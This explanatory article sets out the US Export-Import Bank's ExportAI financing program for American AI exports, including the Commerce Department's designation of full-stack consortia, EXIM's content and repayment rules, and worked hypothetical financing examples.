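# ExportAI: the US Export-Import Bank's financing program for American AI exports

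## What EXIM is and how the AI program came about

ExportAI is a financing program of the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), the federal agency that helps foreign customers pay for American goods and services. Through the program, EXIM offers loans, loan guarantees and insurance on easier terms than its usual ones for sales of American AI chips, servers, models, applications and security software. EXIM's board approved the program on May 21, 2026. The Commerce Department, not EXIM, chooses which sales get the easier terms, through its separate American AI Exports Program.

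EXIM is an export credit agency, a government body that lends, guarantees or insures so that foreign buyers can buy from its country's exporters. At least 117 such agencies operate across 90 economies, according to *Export-Import Bank* (2026), an overview by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Governments have them for two main reasons. First, exporters often ship goods before they are paid, and the foreign customer may go bankrupt or the customer's country may go to war. Commercial banks sometimes refuse that risk, or charge so much for it that the sale falls through. Second, if one country's agency offers buyers cheap credit, exporters elsewhere will ask their own governments to match it.

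Export credit agencies began as lenders of last resort. Many governments now use them for wider aims, such as supply chains, energy security and emerging technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026). EXIM's two predecessor banks were set up by the Roosevelt administration in 1934, one to lend to the Soviet Union and the other to lend to Cuba. Congress gave the present bank its charter in 1945 and has renewed it periodically since. The current charter expires on December 31, 2026. As of December 1, Congress had not decided whether to extend it, according to *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

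EXIM is fairly small. In fiscal year 2025 it approved $8.7 billion of financing and insurance. It estimates that this supported $10.1 billion of exports, less than 1 percent of all US exports that year. In medium- and long-term export credit, which finances power plants and data centers, EXIM ranked seventh in the world in 2025 with about $5 billion. Italy provided $26 billion and China $24 billion, according to EXIM estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service.

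### One sale, three ways to finance it

EXIM supports foreign sales with three main instruments. With a direct loan, EXIM lends the money to the foreign buyer. With a loan guarantee, a commercial bank lends the money and EXIM promises to repay the bank if the buyer does not. Export credit insurance protects the exporter or a bank against a buyer's failure to pay, in return for a premium.

Suppose an American company sells $1 million of servers to a hospital group abroad. Every part is American, so EXIM's rules on foreign content don't affect the calculation. The hospital group wants five years to pay.

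Under a guarantee, the hospitals first pay 15 percent in cash, or $150,000, and a commercial bank lends them the other $850,000. EXIM's *Medium-Term Insurance*, a guide to a closely related product, describes the usual steps. The lender reviews three years of the buyer's financial statements, approves the loan and draws up a promissory note with the buyer. When the exporter presents the shipping documents, the lender pays the exporter. The exporter then has its full $1 million, and the debt is between the hospitals and the bank. The hospitals generally repay it every six months, which over five years makes ten installments of $85,000, plus interest.

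If the hospitals pay four installments and stop, they still owe $510,000 plus accrued interest. EXIM pays the bank the full amount and takes over the claim against the hospitals, so neither the bank nor the exporter loses anything. EXIM's *How Can Loan Guarantees Help U.S. Businesses?* describes an "85 percent guarantee," which can mislead because EXIM elsewhere advertises cover of 100 percent. The 85 percent is the share of the contract price that the loan may finance, and the 100 percent is the share of that loan's principal and interest that EXIM promises to repay.

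With a direct loan, the down payment is the same but no commercial bank is involved. EXIM lends the hospitals the $850,000 to pay the exporter. If they stop paying after four installments, EXIM directly bears the $510,000 loss. EXIM fixes the interest rate on a direct loan based on what the US Treasury pays to borrow, whereas the buyer and the bank negotiate the rate on a guaranteed loan, and it usually floats.

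Insurance works best for quicker deals. Suppose the hospitals can pay within a year, and the exporter is willing to wait for its money if someone covers the risk. The exporter ships the servers on credit and buys a policy, and no one makes a loan. Exporters often include the cost of the policy in the selling price, according to the International Trade Administration, the export-promotion arm of the Commerce Department. A policy on a single buyer covers 90 percent, according to EXIM's *Comparison of Short-Term Export Credit Insurance Policies* (2026), so if the hospitals never pay, EXIM pays the exporter $900,000 and the exporter loses $100,000. Policies on many buyers cover up to 95 percent. Unlike a guarantee, this kind of insurance leaves the seller with part of the risk.

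EXIM charges interest, fees or premiums on all three, intended to cover its losses. The full faith and credit of the United States backs all three, so taxpayers would make up the difference if the charges and reserves fell short. None is a grant, because the buyer owes the money back in every case.

For ExportAI, EXIM lists insurance and guarantees for medium-term sales, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. Medium-term financing might cover cloud systems or cybersecurity tools, and long-term financing might cover construction of a foreign data center, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports*, published on the eve of the board's vote.

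### When EXIM may step in

Commercial banks already lend to foreign buyers, and private companies sell export credit insurance. Congress therefore specified in *The Charter of the Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2021) that EXIM "should supplement and encourage, and not compete with, private capital." People usually shorten this to the rule that EXIM acts where private lenders are unable or unwilling to, and EXIM uses nearly those words in its brochures for exporters.

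The shorthand is fair but incomplete. The charter uses the words "unwilling or unable" in a reporting requirement, under which EXIM must sort its loans and long-term guarantees by purpose each year. The purposes include taking on risks that exporters or private financial institutions are unwilling or unable to take, overcoming limits in private export finance (such as loans that are too short), and meeting competition from a foreign government's export credit. That last purpose is a ground for lending in its own right. Even if a private bank is willing to lend to the hospitals at a market rate, EXIM may still step in if, say, a Chinese agency is offering them something cheaper. The charter directs EXIM to offer terms "fully competitive" with those that rival governments support.

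EXIM's financing is meant to produce sales that would not have happened without it, a goal the bank calls additionality. To check this, the bank may ask an applicant to show either that a foreign competitor has government backing or that commercial finance is not available at competitive rates.

Congress eased some of EXIM's requirements for AI exporters well before ExportAI. When it renewed the bank's charter in 2019, it created the China and Transformational Exports Program to counter Chinese export subsidies and keep the United States ahead in ten fields of technology, including AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and renewable energy. According to the Congressional Research Service, exporters in these fields can get the program's more generous terms without showing that they face Chinese competition. Exporters in other fields must show it, which may be difficult because China's export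 lending is opaque. All exporters, including those in AI, must still meet the charter's other main test, which allows EXIM to lend only with a "reasonable assurance of repayment."

### From an executive order to a board vote

EXIM could thus lend for AI exports before ExportAI existed. By early May 2026, before the board's vote, it had already backed at least one data center, approving a $66 million guarantee of US exports for a project in Côte d'Ivoire. The White House added a push to make AI exports a priority across the government.

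The AI program began with Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order, published by the White House as *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), has two main parts. The first gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program and told it to invite proposals from groups of companies. Each group must offer a full-stack package, which combines hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. Commerce then selects packages in consultation with other departments, a decision known as designation.

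The second half of the order gives designated packages "priority access" to the government's existing financing tools and has the State Department coordinate the agencies that hold them. The order doesn't mention EXIM by name, but it cites the part of the US Code that contains the bank's charter next to the words "direct loans and loan guarantees." It also covers equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies, which come under other statutes. The order created no new lending power or fund, and the president made all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations."

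The American AI Exports Program launched on October 21, 2025, 90 days after the order. At that point it consisted of a website and a request for information from industry. The next day, EXIM (2025) promised its "full suite of financing tools" in a statement of support and cited the China and Transformational Exports Program as its existing mandate to finance AI. The statement contained no new terms for AI exporters.

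Those took another seven months. The Commerce Department opened its first call for proposals on April 1, 2026, with a deadline of June 30. Fang and Fu (2026) reported in *US Export Credit Agency Passes AI Initiative* that EXIM's board approved ExportAI on May 21 by three votes to none. By mid-November the Commerce Department was planning to name more than two dozen firms, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026).

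The unanimous vote came from only three members, because two of the board's five seats were vacant that month. The board needs three members for a quorum, so a single absence would have stopped the vote. Between 2015 and 2019, the board lacked a quorum for nearly four years and could not approve larger, long-term deals.

The program the board approved mostly changes EXIM's financing terms. When EXIM works out how much to finance for an export that Commerce has designated, it can count some foreign-made parts that it would otherwise leave out. Exporters can also submit a simpler statement instead of a detailed certification of where their product's content comes from. The Daily Signal's *Agency Approves ExportAI Initiative in Trump Tech Dominance Push* (2026), based on documents from the bank's deliberations, presented the program as EXIM's way of carrying out the July 2025 order. That seems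 right, although the order didn't require anything so specific of the bank.

The summary that Nextgov/FCW saw before the vote named no companies or rival countries and contained nothing on the export of advanced chips, which Washington was then debating. EXIM's program page now lists chips first among eligible hardware.

### "Potentially billions"

In its May 21 announcement, EXIM (2026) wrote that it was "unlocking potentially billions in financing for U.S. AI exports." It gave no other figure and mentioned no fund or reserved amount, so the phrase does not describe a budget.

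Congress had not set aside money for the AI program when the board voted. Its funding law for fiscal year 2026, passed before the vote, allowed EXIM $125 million for administration and $20 million for program costs, and gave the bank's inspector general $8.86 million. None of these amounts is specific to AI. For 2027, the administration has requested $200 million for program costs, ten times as much. EXIM says deals in critical minerals and the ten transformational fields need larger reserves than it can fund from competitive fees. Some of that money could support AI sales, but the request is not specifically for AI.

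Congress requires EXIM to reserve at least 20 percent of its total financing authority, or $27 billion out of $135 billion, for the China and Transformational Exports Program. This requirement predates ExportAI and is the closest thing AI exports have to a set-aside. The reserve is a share of the legal limit on EXIM's financing, not a cash fund, and AI shares it with the program's other nine fields and with any export that faces Chinese competition.

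EXIM can legally lend billions of dollars for AI exports, but its lending depends on who applies, so whether it does will depend on buyers and exporters as much as on the bank. In fiscal 2025 the whole China and Transformational Exports Program made up 23.5 percent of EXIM's approvals, or about $2 billion. Reaching even $1 billion for AI would take about fifteen deals the size of the Ivorian data center. But a single large project could raise the total a lot. In February 2026 the board approved a loan of up to $10 billion for Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals, which is more than everything EXIM approved in fiscal 2025.

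### The change of name

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," or SI. EXIM accordingly renamed ExportAI as ExportSI, and the Commerce Department's program became the American SI Exports Program. By October 2, Commerce had updated the web page of its AI export office, now the *National SI Center* (International Trade Administration, 2026).

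Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. The new label therefore doesn't depend on how capable a system is, although researchers and AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order also exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. An exporter of servers or translation software is thus as eligible for EXIM's help as before.

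Some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). EXIM's program page uses the name "ExportSI Initiative" throughout, but the contact email address it gives exporters begins with "ExportAI."

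## How the Commerce Department decides which AI exports qualify

The Commerce Department designates AI export packages offered by groups of companies, which it calls consortia. Designation makes a package eligible for ExportAI's easier terms. The department recognizes two kinds of consortia. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers a complete AI system to foreign markets in general, while an "on-demand" consortium forms to make one specific sale.

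Commerce began with pre-set packages, to give US officials a menu of vetted American options they could present to foreign governments and companies. The call for proposals opened on April 1, 2026, and the International Trade Administration published the detailed rules in a notice on April 10.

### Putting a package together

Suppose the server maker that sold to the foreign hospital group now wants to sell AI systems to hospitals across Southeast Asia. Servers alone won't qualify. The company needs partners, so that the group as a whole covers five layers:

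- hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines and labeling systems, which collect, clean and prepare data
- AI models
- security for the models and the systems around them
- applications for a particular use, in this case perhaps software that reads X-rays

The consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but a buyer such as a hospital can buy just the layers it wants. The company that supplies the largest share of each layer by value must be a member. Commerce sets no minimum number of members and lets one company cover several layers, so a very large firm could in principle supply most of a package itself. A company can also join more than one consortium.

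One member, the "anchor," leads the group and submits the proposal. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and experience selling abroad. It can't have a foreign parent, so the US subsidiary of a Korean electronics group could join the hospital consortium but not lead it.

Commerce is much stricter about "countries of concern." The law firm Pillsbury names six: Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Maduro-era Venezuela, and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Companies based in these countries, or controlled by owners from them, may not be members, subcontractors or local partners. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a client memo from another law firm, describes the result as a "near total" exclusion of Chinese technology. The exclusion may have a gap for hardware. Applicants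 must disclose any hardware products that come from such companies, which would make little sense if Commerce rejected every package with a Chinese-made component.

AI models also have an ownership test, which requires American persons or companies to own and control at least 51 percent of the firm that holds the rights to the model. Commerce relaxes this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The developer can be foreign, but not Chinese, if an American company installs, secures and supports the model.

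### How much of the hardware must be American

The US content test applies only to the hardware layer. If at least 51 percent of that layer's value originates in the US, Commerce presumes that the package meets the content part of its national interest review.

Suppose the hardware for the hospital package is worth $20 million, of which $9 million is chips made in Taiwan and $11 million is produced in American factories. US content is then 55 percent, and the presumption applies. If the group buys $1 million of cooling equipment from a Korean supplier instead of an American one, the share falls to 50 percent and the presumption no longer applies. US content is the value of manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs and assembly, so a chip made in Taiwan doesn't count just because it has an American brand name.

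The group could still succeed at 50 percent. Commerce may ask it to adjust the package or designate the package as it stands. Reaching 51 percent does not guarantee designation, because the department can reject a package for reasons other than its share of American hardware.

Lawyers describe this rule differently. Pillsbury says a proposal must demonstrate 51 percent, while Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) calls it a presumption. The notice gives each reading some support. Commerce lists the hardware test among its requirements, with an exception for certain foreign companies, but later states that a proposal that falls short of the presumption is "not automatically disqualified." Cassidy Levy Kent's reading seems better because the later passage directly addresses proposals that fall short.

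The 51 percent figure applies only to designation. EXIM has its own content rules for how much of a sale it can finance.

### When a foreign company can take a leading part

Foreign companies from countries that are not of concern can join a consortium, but they normally can't be its biggest hardware supplier or own the AI model. Commerce may allow either "in exceptional cases," and it calls the companies granted these exceptions National Champion Enterprises.

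The exception applies only in the model supplier's home country. If an Indonesian company supplies the model for the hospital package, Commerce can designate that package for Indonesia but not for Malaysia or Vietnam. To sell in those countries, the group would need a second package with a model that passes the usual test. The proposal must also explain why including the Indonesian company serves the American national interest, and Commerce consults other departments before it agrees.

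Commerce doesn't explain the exception in its notice. The exception would presumably help in countries whose governments want a domestic company at the center of their AI systems, where an all-American offer might lose. The home-country limit keeps the program from promoting that company's products elsewhere.

The Commerce Department uses "National Champion Enterprise" only for foreign companies. The term is easy to confuse with "AI national champions." *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) mentions reports that the US government will give that name to Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

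### Markets, rivals and the national interest

Every proposal must name at least one target country or regional bloc, identify the foreign competition there, and explain why the package would advance American interests in that market. It doesn't have to name a buyer, though applicants may attach letters of intent from interested customers.

Commerce has indicated that it finds proposals more persuasive where demand is proven and where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. The server maker's proposal would fit well if a health ministry were comparing its package with a Chinese one. The case would be weaker if the only rival were French, but Commerce could still designate the package, because it may do so for any foreign market. Critics of the program argue that many of the chosen deals would go ahead without help.

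*America's AI Exports Program*, a set of recommendations from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts more weight on demand. It recommends that Commerce look for evidence that customers will keep using a project of the proposed size, and not let "geopolitical signaling" override commercial sense. Its cautionary example is a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, which has reportedly stalled. Commerce counts proven demand in a proposal's favor, but it can designate a group that has no interested customers.

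In the rest of the proposal, the server maker must explain who will build, own and operate the system, how the group will protect privacy and security, and what federal help it wants. It must also identify anything that might need an export license, which is the Commerce Department's permission to send a controlled item abroad.

Commerce first checks that the proposal is complete, which it aims to do within 14 business days. It then consults the Departments of State, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Energy, along with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The secretary of commerce makes the final decision, which the department aims to issue within 60 days of finding the proposal complete. EXIM is not on the list of agencies to consult, so the bank has no formal role in deciding which packages qualify for its easier terms.

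The decision rests on a broad judgment about the national interest. Commerce considers four things:

- whether the proposal complies with the program's rules
- whether it would advance the goals of the July 2025 executive order, which include extending American leadership in AI and reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology
- national security, including who will use the system and for what
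- the quality of its cybersecurity

The secretary has a great deal of discretion because there is no scoring formula and the weight of each factor can vary between proposals. This also makes decisions hard for outsiders to check, since two packages with the same hardware content and target market could have different outcomes.

Commerce set no cap on the number of packages it will designate and promised to designate every one it finds to be in the national interest. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs*, it may reject a proposal if, for example, the group can't confirm that it meets the ownership rules or someone associated with a member is under criminal investigation over export controls. Rejected applicants can revise their proposals and try again.

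### 78 applications, 33 packages

Consortia submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce, told a congressional hearing in July that this was "probably three times" the department's internal estimate. He said the applicants included small and medium-sized businesses as well as major AI companies, as IANS (2026) reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*.

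The review took longer than planned. Under Commerce's timetable, a complete proposal filed on the last day should have had an answer by about September 19. Commerce announced its first designations about two months later, on November 16.

The Commerce Department named 33 packages, or 42 percent of the number of applications. The final success rate could be higher, because Stan describes the 33 as a first group and Commerce may still designate some of the other 45.

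The published list has 19 distinct anchor companies, several of which lead more than one consortium, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). They include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Armada (2026), which sells computing infrastructure that customers can keep under their own country's control, announced its selection the same day. A popular chip or model may appear in more packages than the list of leaders suggests, because a company can supply part of a package without leading it.

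For example, Salesforce, a business software company, leads one of the 33. Its package runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud architecture, using American infrastructure, and Informatica's software manages the data. Customers get AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which run on Salesforce's xGen models or other companies' models. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

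A foreign ministry could presumably buy this package without building a data center, because Commerce counts cloud services as part of the hardware layer. A "full-stack" export therefore doesn't have to include shipping chips abroad. A package built around a new data center would need far more money up front, so its buyer would have more use for EXIM's long-term loans.

### What designation brings

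Commerce promises designated packages "one or more" of four kinds of help, and only when officials judge that it serves American interests:

- introductions to foreign officials, and support for the group's bid in particular deals
- a place at the program's events
- priority in the review of export license applications
- priority referrals to federal agencies that offer financing, which include EXIM

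The Foreign Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's staff abroad, does much of the diplomatic work. It has about 200 people and operates at roughly a third of US diplomatic posts, IANS reported. At the July hearing, lawmakers heard concerns about whether that was enough. Fogel replied that the offices cover about 95 percent of the world's economic output. That figure shows the service is in the right countries, but not that its staff have time to promote 33 packages on top of their other work.

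The April notice offers designated groups priority "routing" of referrals, but each agency still applies its own legal powers and lending standards. *AI Consortia*, the U.S. Department of Commerce's program page, can make this benefit sound stronger by telling companies that designated groups "receive priority access to federal financing." If the server maker's group finds a hospital that wants to buy, Commerce can send the deal to EXIM quickly, but EXIM must still find a reasonable assurance that the hospital will repay, and it can refuse.

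Commerce also states that designation guarantees neither an export license nor a sale. The group isn't guaranteed the government's backing against competitors either, because officials can support another designated package or an American company outside the program.

### Applications for specific sales

EXIM finances actual sales, and a place on the menu does not give a group a buyer. The program's next stage is closer to how the bank works. Commerce announced that it would open applications on November 30, 2026, for on-demand consortia, which form in response to a specific opportunity abroad and have to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

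This could be much simpler for the server maker. If a hospital in Jakarta wants servers and X-ray software but already has its own data tools and security, the company needs only one software partner. Smaller exporters may gain the most, since they could apply with a single deal without first assembling a complete system.

On-demand applications should also give Commerce firmer evidence, because the buyer is known and officials can ask who else is bidding and what the system is for, while a pre-set group can only describe a market in general terms. The April notice covered only pre-set groups and left the on-demand rules for later guidance, so its 51 percent presumption does not automatically apply to on-demand sales.

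## What EXIM will finance and on what terms

After Commerce designates an export, EXIM decides how much of it to finance and how the buyer must repay. EXIM's description of ExportAI doesn't mention any special interest rate, fee or repayment period. The program mainly raises the amount the bank can finance when part of an export is foreign-made. This is common with AI hardware because many chips and servers come at least partly from Asia.

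EXIM lists the same five layers of eligible technology as Commerce, from hardware to applications. Its hardware list also includes cooling systems and other data center technology.

Eligibility also depends on the buyer. The law bars EXIM from financing defense goods, with a few exceptions, and EXIM's general guidelines for loans and guarantees treat anything sold to a military organization as a defense good unless there is proof to the contrary. Hospital equipment is one of the exceptions, so a military hospital could probably get financing for the server maker's X-ray system, while an army that wanted the same servers to plan its supply routes probably couldn't.

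### How the buyer repays

Medium-term insurance, one of ExportAI's tools, suits only smaller sales. EXIM's general guidelines limit it to deals that need no more than $10 million of cover and have repayment terms of up to five years. The hospital group's $1 million server purchase would fit, but the buyer of a $400 million data center would need a guarantee or a direct loan.

Many of the terms come from the OECD Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, an agreement among 11 participants to limit how generous their export credit agencies can be. The participants include the United States, the European Union and Japan, but not China.

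The Arrangement occasionally lets a buyer pay less than the usual 15 percent in cash, but EXIM generally finances more than 85 percent only if at least 85 percent of the export is American, which is hard to achieve with AI hardware. Repayment usually starts six months after the exporter has finished its part of the contract. If the exporter is helping to build a data center, that means six months after the center is ready to operate.

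EXIM charges interest on direct loans at one percentage point above a US Treasury rate. It uses the three-year Treasury rate for loans of up to five years and the rates on longer-term Treasuries for longer loans. If the three-year rate were 4 percent, the buyer would pay 5 percent interest on a five-year loan.

EXIM also charges an exposure fee for taking on the credit risk. The fee depends partly on the buyer's country and the length of the loan, and EXIM can lend the buyer the money to pay it. A separate commitment fee starts 60 days after approval and applies to money the buyer has not yet drawn, so it could become substantial for a data center that takes years to build.

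The length of the loan depends on the size and nature of the contract, within the Arrangement's limits. EXIM also won't let a loan outlast the useful life of the goods, which could be a tighter limit for AI than for most infrastructure. A data center building may last for decades, but its owner may want to replace the chips after several years, so a loan that mainly pays for chips might have to be fairly short.

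EXIM can also finance some local costs, such as concrete and construction workers in the buyer's country, up to 40 or 50 percent of the eligible export price. This matters mostly for large projects. In one EXIM example, an exporter building a solar plant in Angola has $80 million of eligible exports. EXIM finances $68 million of that plus $40 million of local work, for a total of $108 million.

The other rule is that exports travelling by sea must go on US-flagged ships if EXIM makes a direct loan of any size, or a guarantee that exceeds $20 million or seven years. No other major export credit agency has such a requirement, according to EXIM's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition*, which covers 2025. The rule would not apply to servers sent by air, but it might apply to heavy cooling equipment.

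### The ordinary limit on foreign parts

For medium- and long-term deals, EXIM generally finances the lesser of two amounts:

- 85 percent of the price of all eligible goods and services
- the full value of the US content in those goods and services

Suppose the hospital group's $1 million of servers are 90 percent American. EXIM can finance the smaller of $850,000 (85 percent of the price) and $900,000 (the American content), so it can finance $850,000, the same as if every part were American. If the servers are only 60 percent American, EXIM can finance $600,000, and the hospitals must find $400,000 elsewhere instead of $150,000. Foreign parts therefore don't reduce the financing until they exceed 15 percent of the price. Beyond that, each extra dollar of foreign parts reduces the financing by a dollar.

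Goods must also ship from the United States to be eligible. A Taiwanese chip inside a server that ships from Texas is eligible foreign content, so EXIM includes it in the price when it calculates the 85 percent. If the same chip ships directly from Taiwan to a customer in Jakarta, EXIM leaves it out. EXIM also excludes goods that merely pass through the country, such as a finished foreign server sent through an American warehouse.

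EXIM measures foreign content by what it cost the exporter and counts the rest of the eligible price as American. Suppose an American chip designer pays a factory in Taiwan $10,000 for a chip, then exports it from the United States for $30,000. Under EXIM's definition, the chip has $20,000 of US content. But if a server maker buys the chip for $30,000 and exports it in a server, the whole $30,000 would seem to be foreign content. Commerce's 51 percent test for packages counts the value of American manufacturing, so the same product can have a higher US share at EXIM than at Commerce.

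EXIM has separate rules for software. Technology developed abroad counts as US content once an American company has owned it for a year. EXIM gives the example of a $6 million software package built around a $1.5 million Japanese module. The bank can finance $4.5 million if the American exporter bought the module six months before applying, or $5.1 million if it has owned the module for more than a year. An AI model bought from a foreign developer could presumably qualify as US content in the same way.

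EXIM also ignores the origin of equipment that an exporter uses to provide a service but doesn't sell to the customer. EXIM's example is a Korean-made crane used on a construction job. By the same logic, Taiwanese chips in an American company's own data center might not count as foreign content in a contract for cloud services. The content rules would then matter most when the customer buys the hardware.

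### The looser rule AI exporters already had

The charter does not specifically require EXIM's content formula, and the bank's board can change it without an act of Congress. The formula is a compromise between the interests of organized labor and industry.

In December 2020, EXIM's board approved a separate policy for the ten transformational fields, including AI (EXIM 2020). In these fields, a medium- or long-term deal can get full support if at least 51 percent of its content is American. The threshold had been 85 percent, according to EXIM's *Information Request on U.S. and Foreign Content in Transformational Exports* (2021).

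Full support normally means 85 percent of the eligible price. The hospital group could therefore borrow $850,000 instead of $600,000 for servers that are 60 percent American. EXIM excludes Chinese parts from the eligible price, so if $100,000 of the servers' value came from China, it would finance 85 percent of the remaining $900,000, or $765,000.

An exporter in these fields can still apply if less than 51 percent of the deal is American, but to justify the support it must meet at least one of seven conditions in EXIM's *SUB-51% U.S. CONTENT CRITERIA* and submit a written plan to expand its American workforce over the next three to five years. To meet one of the conditions, for example, the deal might be worth at least $100 million or keep a particular American factory open, or the exporter might show that buying from a large American supplier would raise prices by 20 percent. An exporter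 that doesn't follow its workforce plan may lose access to the easier terms.

### What ExportAI adds

ExportAI lets EXIM count "Modified Eligible Foreign Content" for exports that Commerce has designated. EXIM doesn't define the term on its program page. It says that including this content adds $80 million or more of support, roughly one-third more than before, but doesn't describe the deal behind those numbers.

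Suppose an American company sells equipment for a data center for $400 million, of which $240 million is US content. Under the ordinary formula, EXIM can finance the smaller of 85 percent of the price ($340 million) and the US content ($240 million). If ExportAI lets it also count $80 million of foreign parts, EXIM could finance $320 million, which is the one-third increase it advertises. The buyer would then have to find $80 million elsewhere instead of $160 million.

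But the comparison with the ordinary formula may overstate how generous ExportAI is. The equipment in the example is 60 percent American, so it passes the 51 percent test from 2020. If all of it ships from the United States and none of it is Chinese, EXIM could already finance $340 million, and ExportAI would not raise the amount for this exporter.

ExportAI could make a real difference in financing parts that ship directly from Asia. EXIM describes the program as expanding "the financing base" to include certain foreign content, which may resemble a change the bank made for 5G wireless networks. In January 2023, its board decided that 5G financing could cover foreign goods shipped from any country where EXIM support is allowed. The bank still finances nothing shipped from China or another prohibited country, and it subtracts the value of any Chinese parts in goods from elsewhere. EXIM's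 *5G Policy Parameters* limits the change to wireless projects.

Suppose $100 million of the data center's foreign equipment consists of servers shipped directly from an Asian factory to the buyer. The table compares the three rules, assuming ExportAI works like the 5G policy. The numbers are again hypothetical.

| Rule | Everything ships from the US | $100 million ships from Asia |
|---|---|---|
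| Ordinary formula | $240 million | $240 million |
| 2020 rule for AI and other transformational fields | $340 million | $255 million |
| ExportAI, if it counts all the foreign parts | $340 million | $340 million |

In the second column, the 2020 rule excludes the Asian servers, so EXIM finances 85 percent of $300 million. Counting the servers raises the financing by one-third, from $255 million to $340 million, which also matches EXIM's advertised figures. The bank hasn't confirmed either calculation, but this one seems more likely because under it AI exporters would gain something they didn't already have.

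It would also help exporters ship directly from foreign factories. A customer in Jakarta who orders servers from a factory in Taiwan would normally want them sent straight there. Under the older rules, EXIM could count the servers only if the exporter assembled them in the United States, or at least did more than pass them through, which could mean shipping chips across the Pacific and back.

The effect on a data center could be larger than the table suggests, because the limit on local costs depends on the eligible export price. If ExportAI followed the 5G policy here too, raising that price from $300 million to $400 million would let EXIM lend up to $200 million for local construction instead of $150 million.

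### A statement instead of a certificate

Exporters normally certify the US and foreign shares of a contract before EXIM pays out. The bank applies those percentages to every payment, whatever is in a particular shipment. If the foreign share later changes materially, the exporter must report it, and EXIM adjusts the remaining payments. This could be a lot of work for a server maker with many suppliers, especially if it switches between them during a long project.

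EXIM's program page does not specify what ExportAI's simpler statement must contain or how the bank will check it.

Some evidence suggests that the paperwork is a burden. In EXIM's survey for 2025, 45 percent of respondents thought that its documentation requirements hurt its competitiveness, up from 33 percent in 2023, and 62 percent thought that the content policy as a whole did. Foreign agencies generally base their support on a company's past exports or expected sales, rather than asking for proof of content in each deal.

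The survey had only 58 respondents, mostly exporters, plus lenders, brokers and others who deal with the bank. Many of them would benefit from looser rules. Their answers are good evidence that the certificates are a nuisance, but weaker evidence that American companies lose sales because of them.

The simpler statement might save less work than it seems to. Under the 5G policy, EXIM checks components and subcomponents for Chinese origin. If it does the same for AI, someone will still have to trace where a server's parts come from. If EXIM relies mainly on the exporter's word, the process will be faster but mistakes will be harder to catch.

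### Does the money still support American jobs?

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that EXIM uses US content as a proxy for American jobs and lowers its support as foreign content rises. Critics can therefore argue that ExportAI weakens the reason for lending. In the first data center example, EXIM's financing rises from $240 million to $320 million while the US content stays at $240 million. The extra $80 million pays for foreign-made parts, and US taxpayers bear the risk. EXIM tells exporters in transformational fields that "the less U.S. content" an export has, the more they must do to justify its support.

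The looser rules also give exporters less reason to buy American equipment. Suppose the company building the data center considers replacing $30 million of American cooling equipment with Korean equipment. It would lose $30 million of financing under the ordinary formula but none under the 2020 rule, because the project would still be 52.5 percent American.

So the link between financing and US content had weakened for AI exporters before ExportAI. The new program may mainly affect where servers are assembled. If EXIM counts servers that ship from Asia, exporters have less reason to build them in the United States. Commerce's 51 percent test gives them more reason to, since American assembly counts toward it, but Commerce can designate a package that falls short.

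EXIM says the program will help American workers by helping American companies win sales. In the launch announcement, its chairman, John Jovanovic, said ExportAI would "strengthen our industrial base here at home" and ensure that future innovation relied on American technology, equipment and workers. The announcement included no jobs estimate.

EXIM may have to finance some foreign content to help American suppliers make a sale. A government that wants a data center needs all of it, including the Taiwanese chips. If EXIM finances only the American parts and a rival agency will finance everything, the government may choose the rival, and the American suppliers would lose their $240 million.

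That is a good argument when the sale depends on the extra financing. If the government would have bought the American system anyway, the $80 million mostly makes it easier to pay for foreign parts.

US content is also a crude measure of jobs, particularly for AI. In the earlier chip example, the designer's $20,000 margin counts as US content just as $20,000 of factory wages would, but it may support far fewer workers. The Climate Leadership Council's *Unlocking EXIM* (2026) recommends that Congress require the bank to study whether its content and shipping rules increase employment in each transformational field, and to propose better measures. Such a study could show whether the ordinary formula protects jobs that the looser rules put at risk.

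EXIM uses a more direct measure in Make More in America, its program for financing factories in the United States. It allows up to $205,336 of financing per job-year, or one job lasting one year. By that standard, an extra $80 million would need to support about 390 job-years, such as 78 jobs lasting five years. EXIM hasn't announced a similar test for ExportAI.

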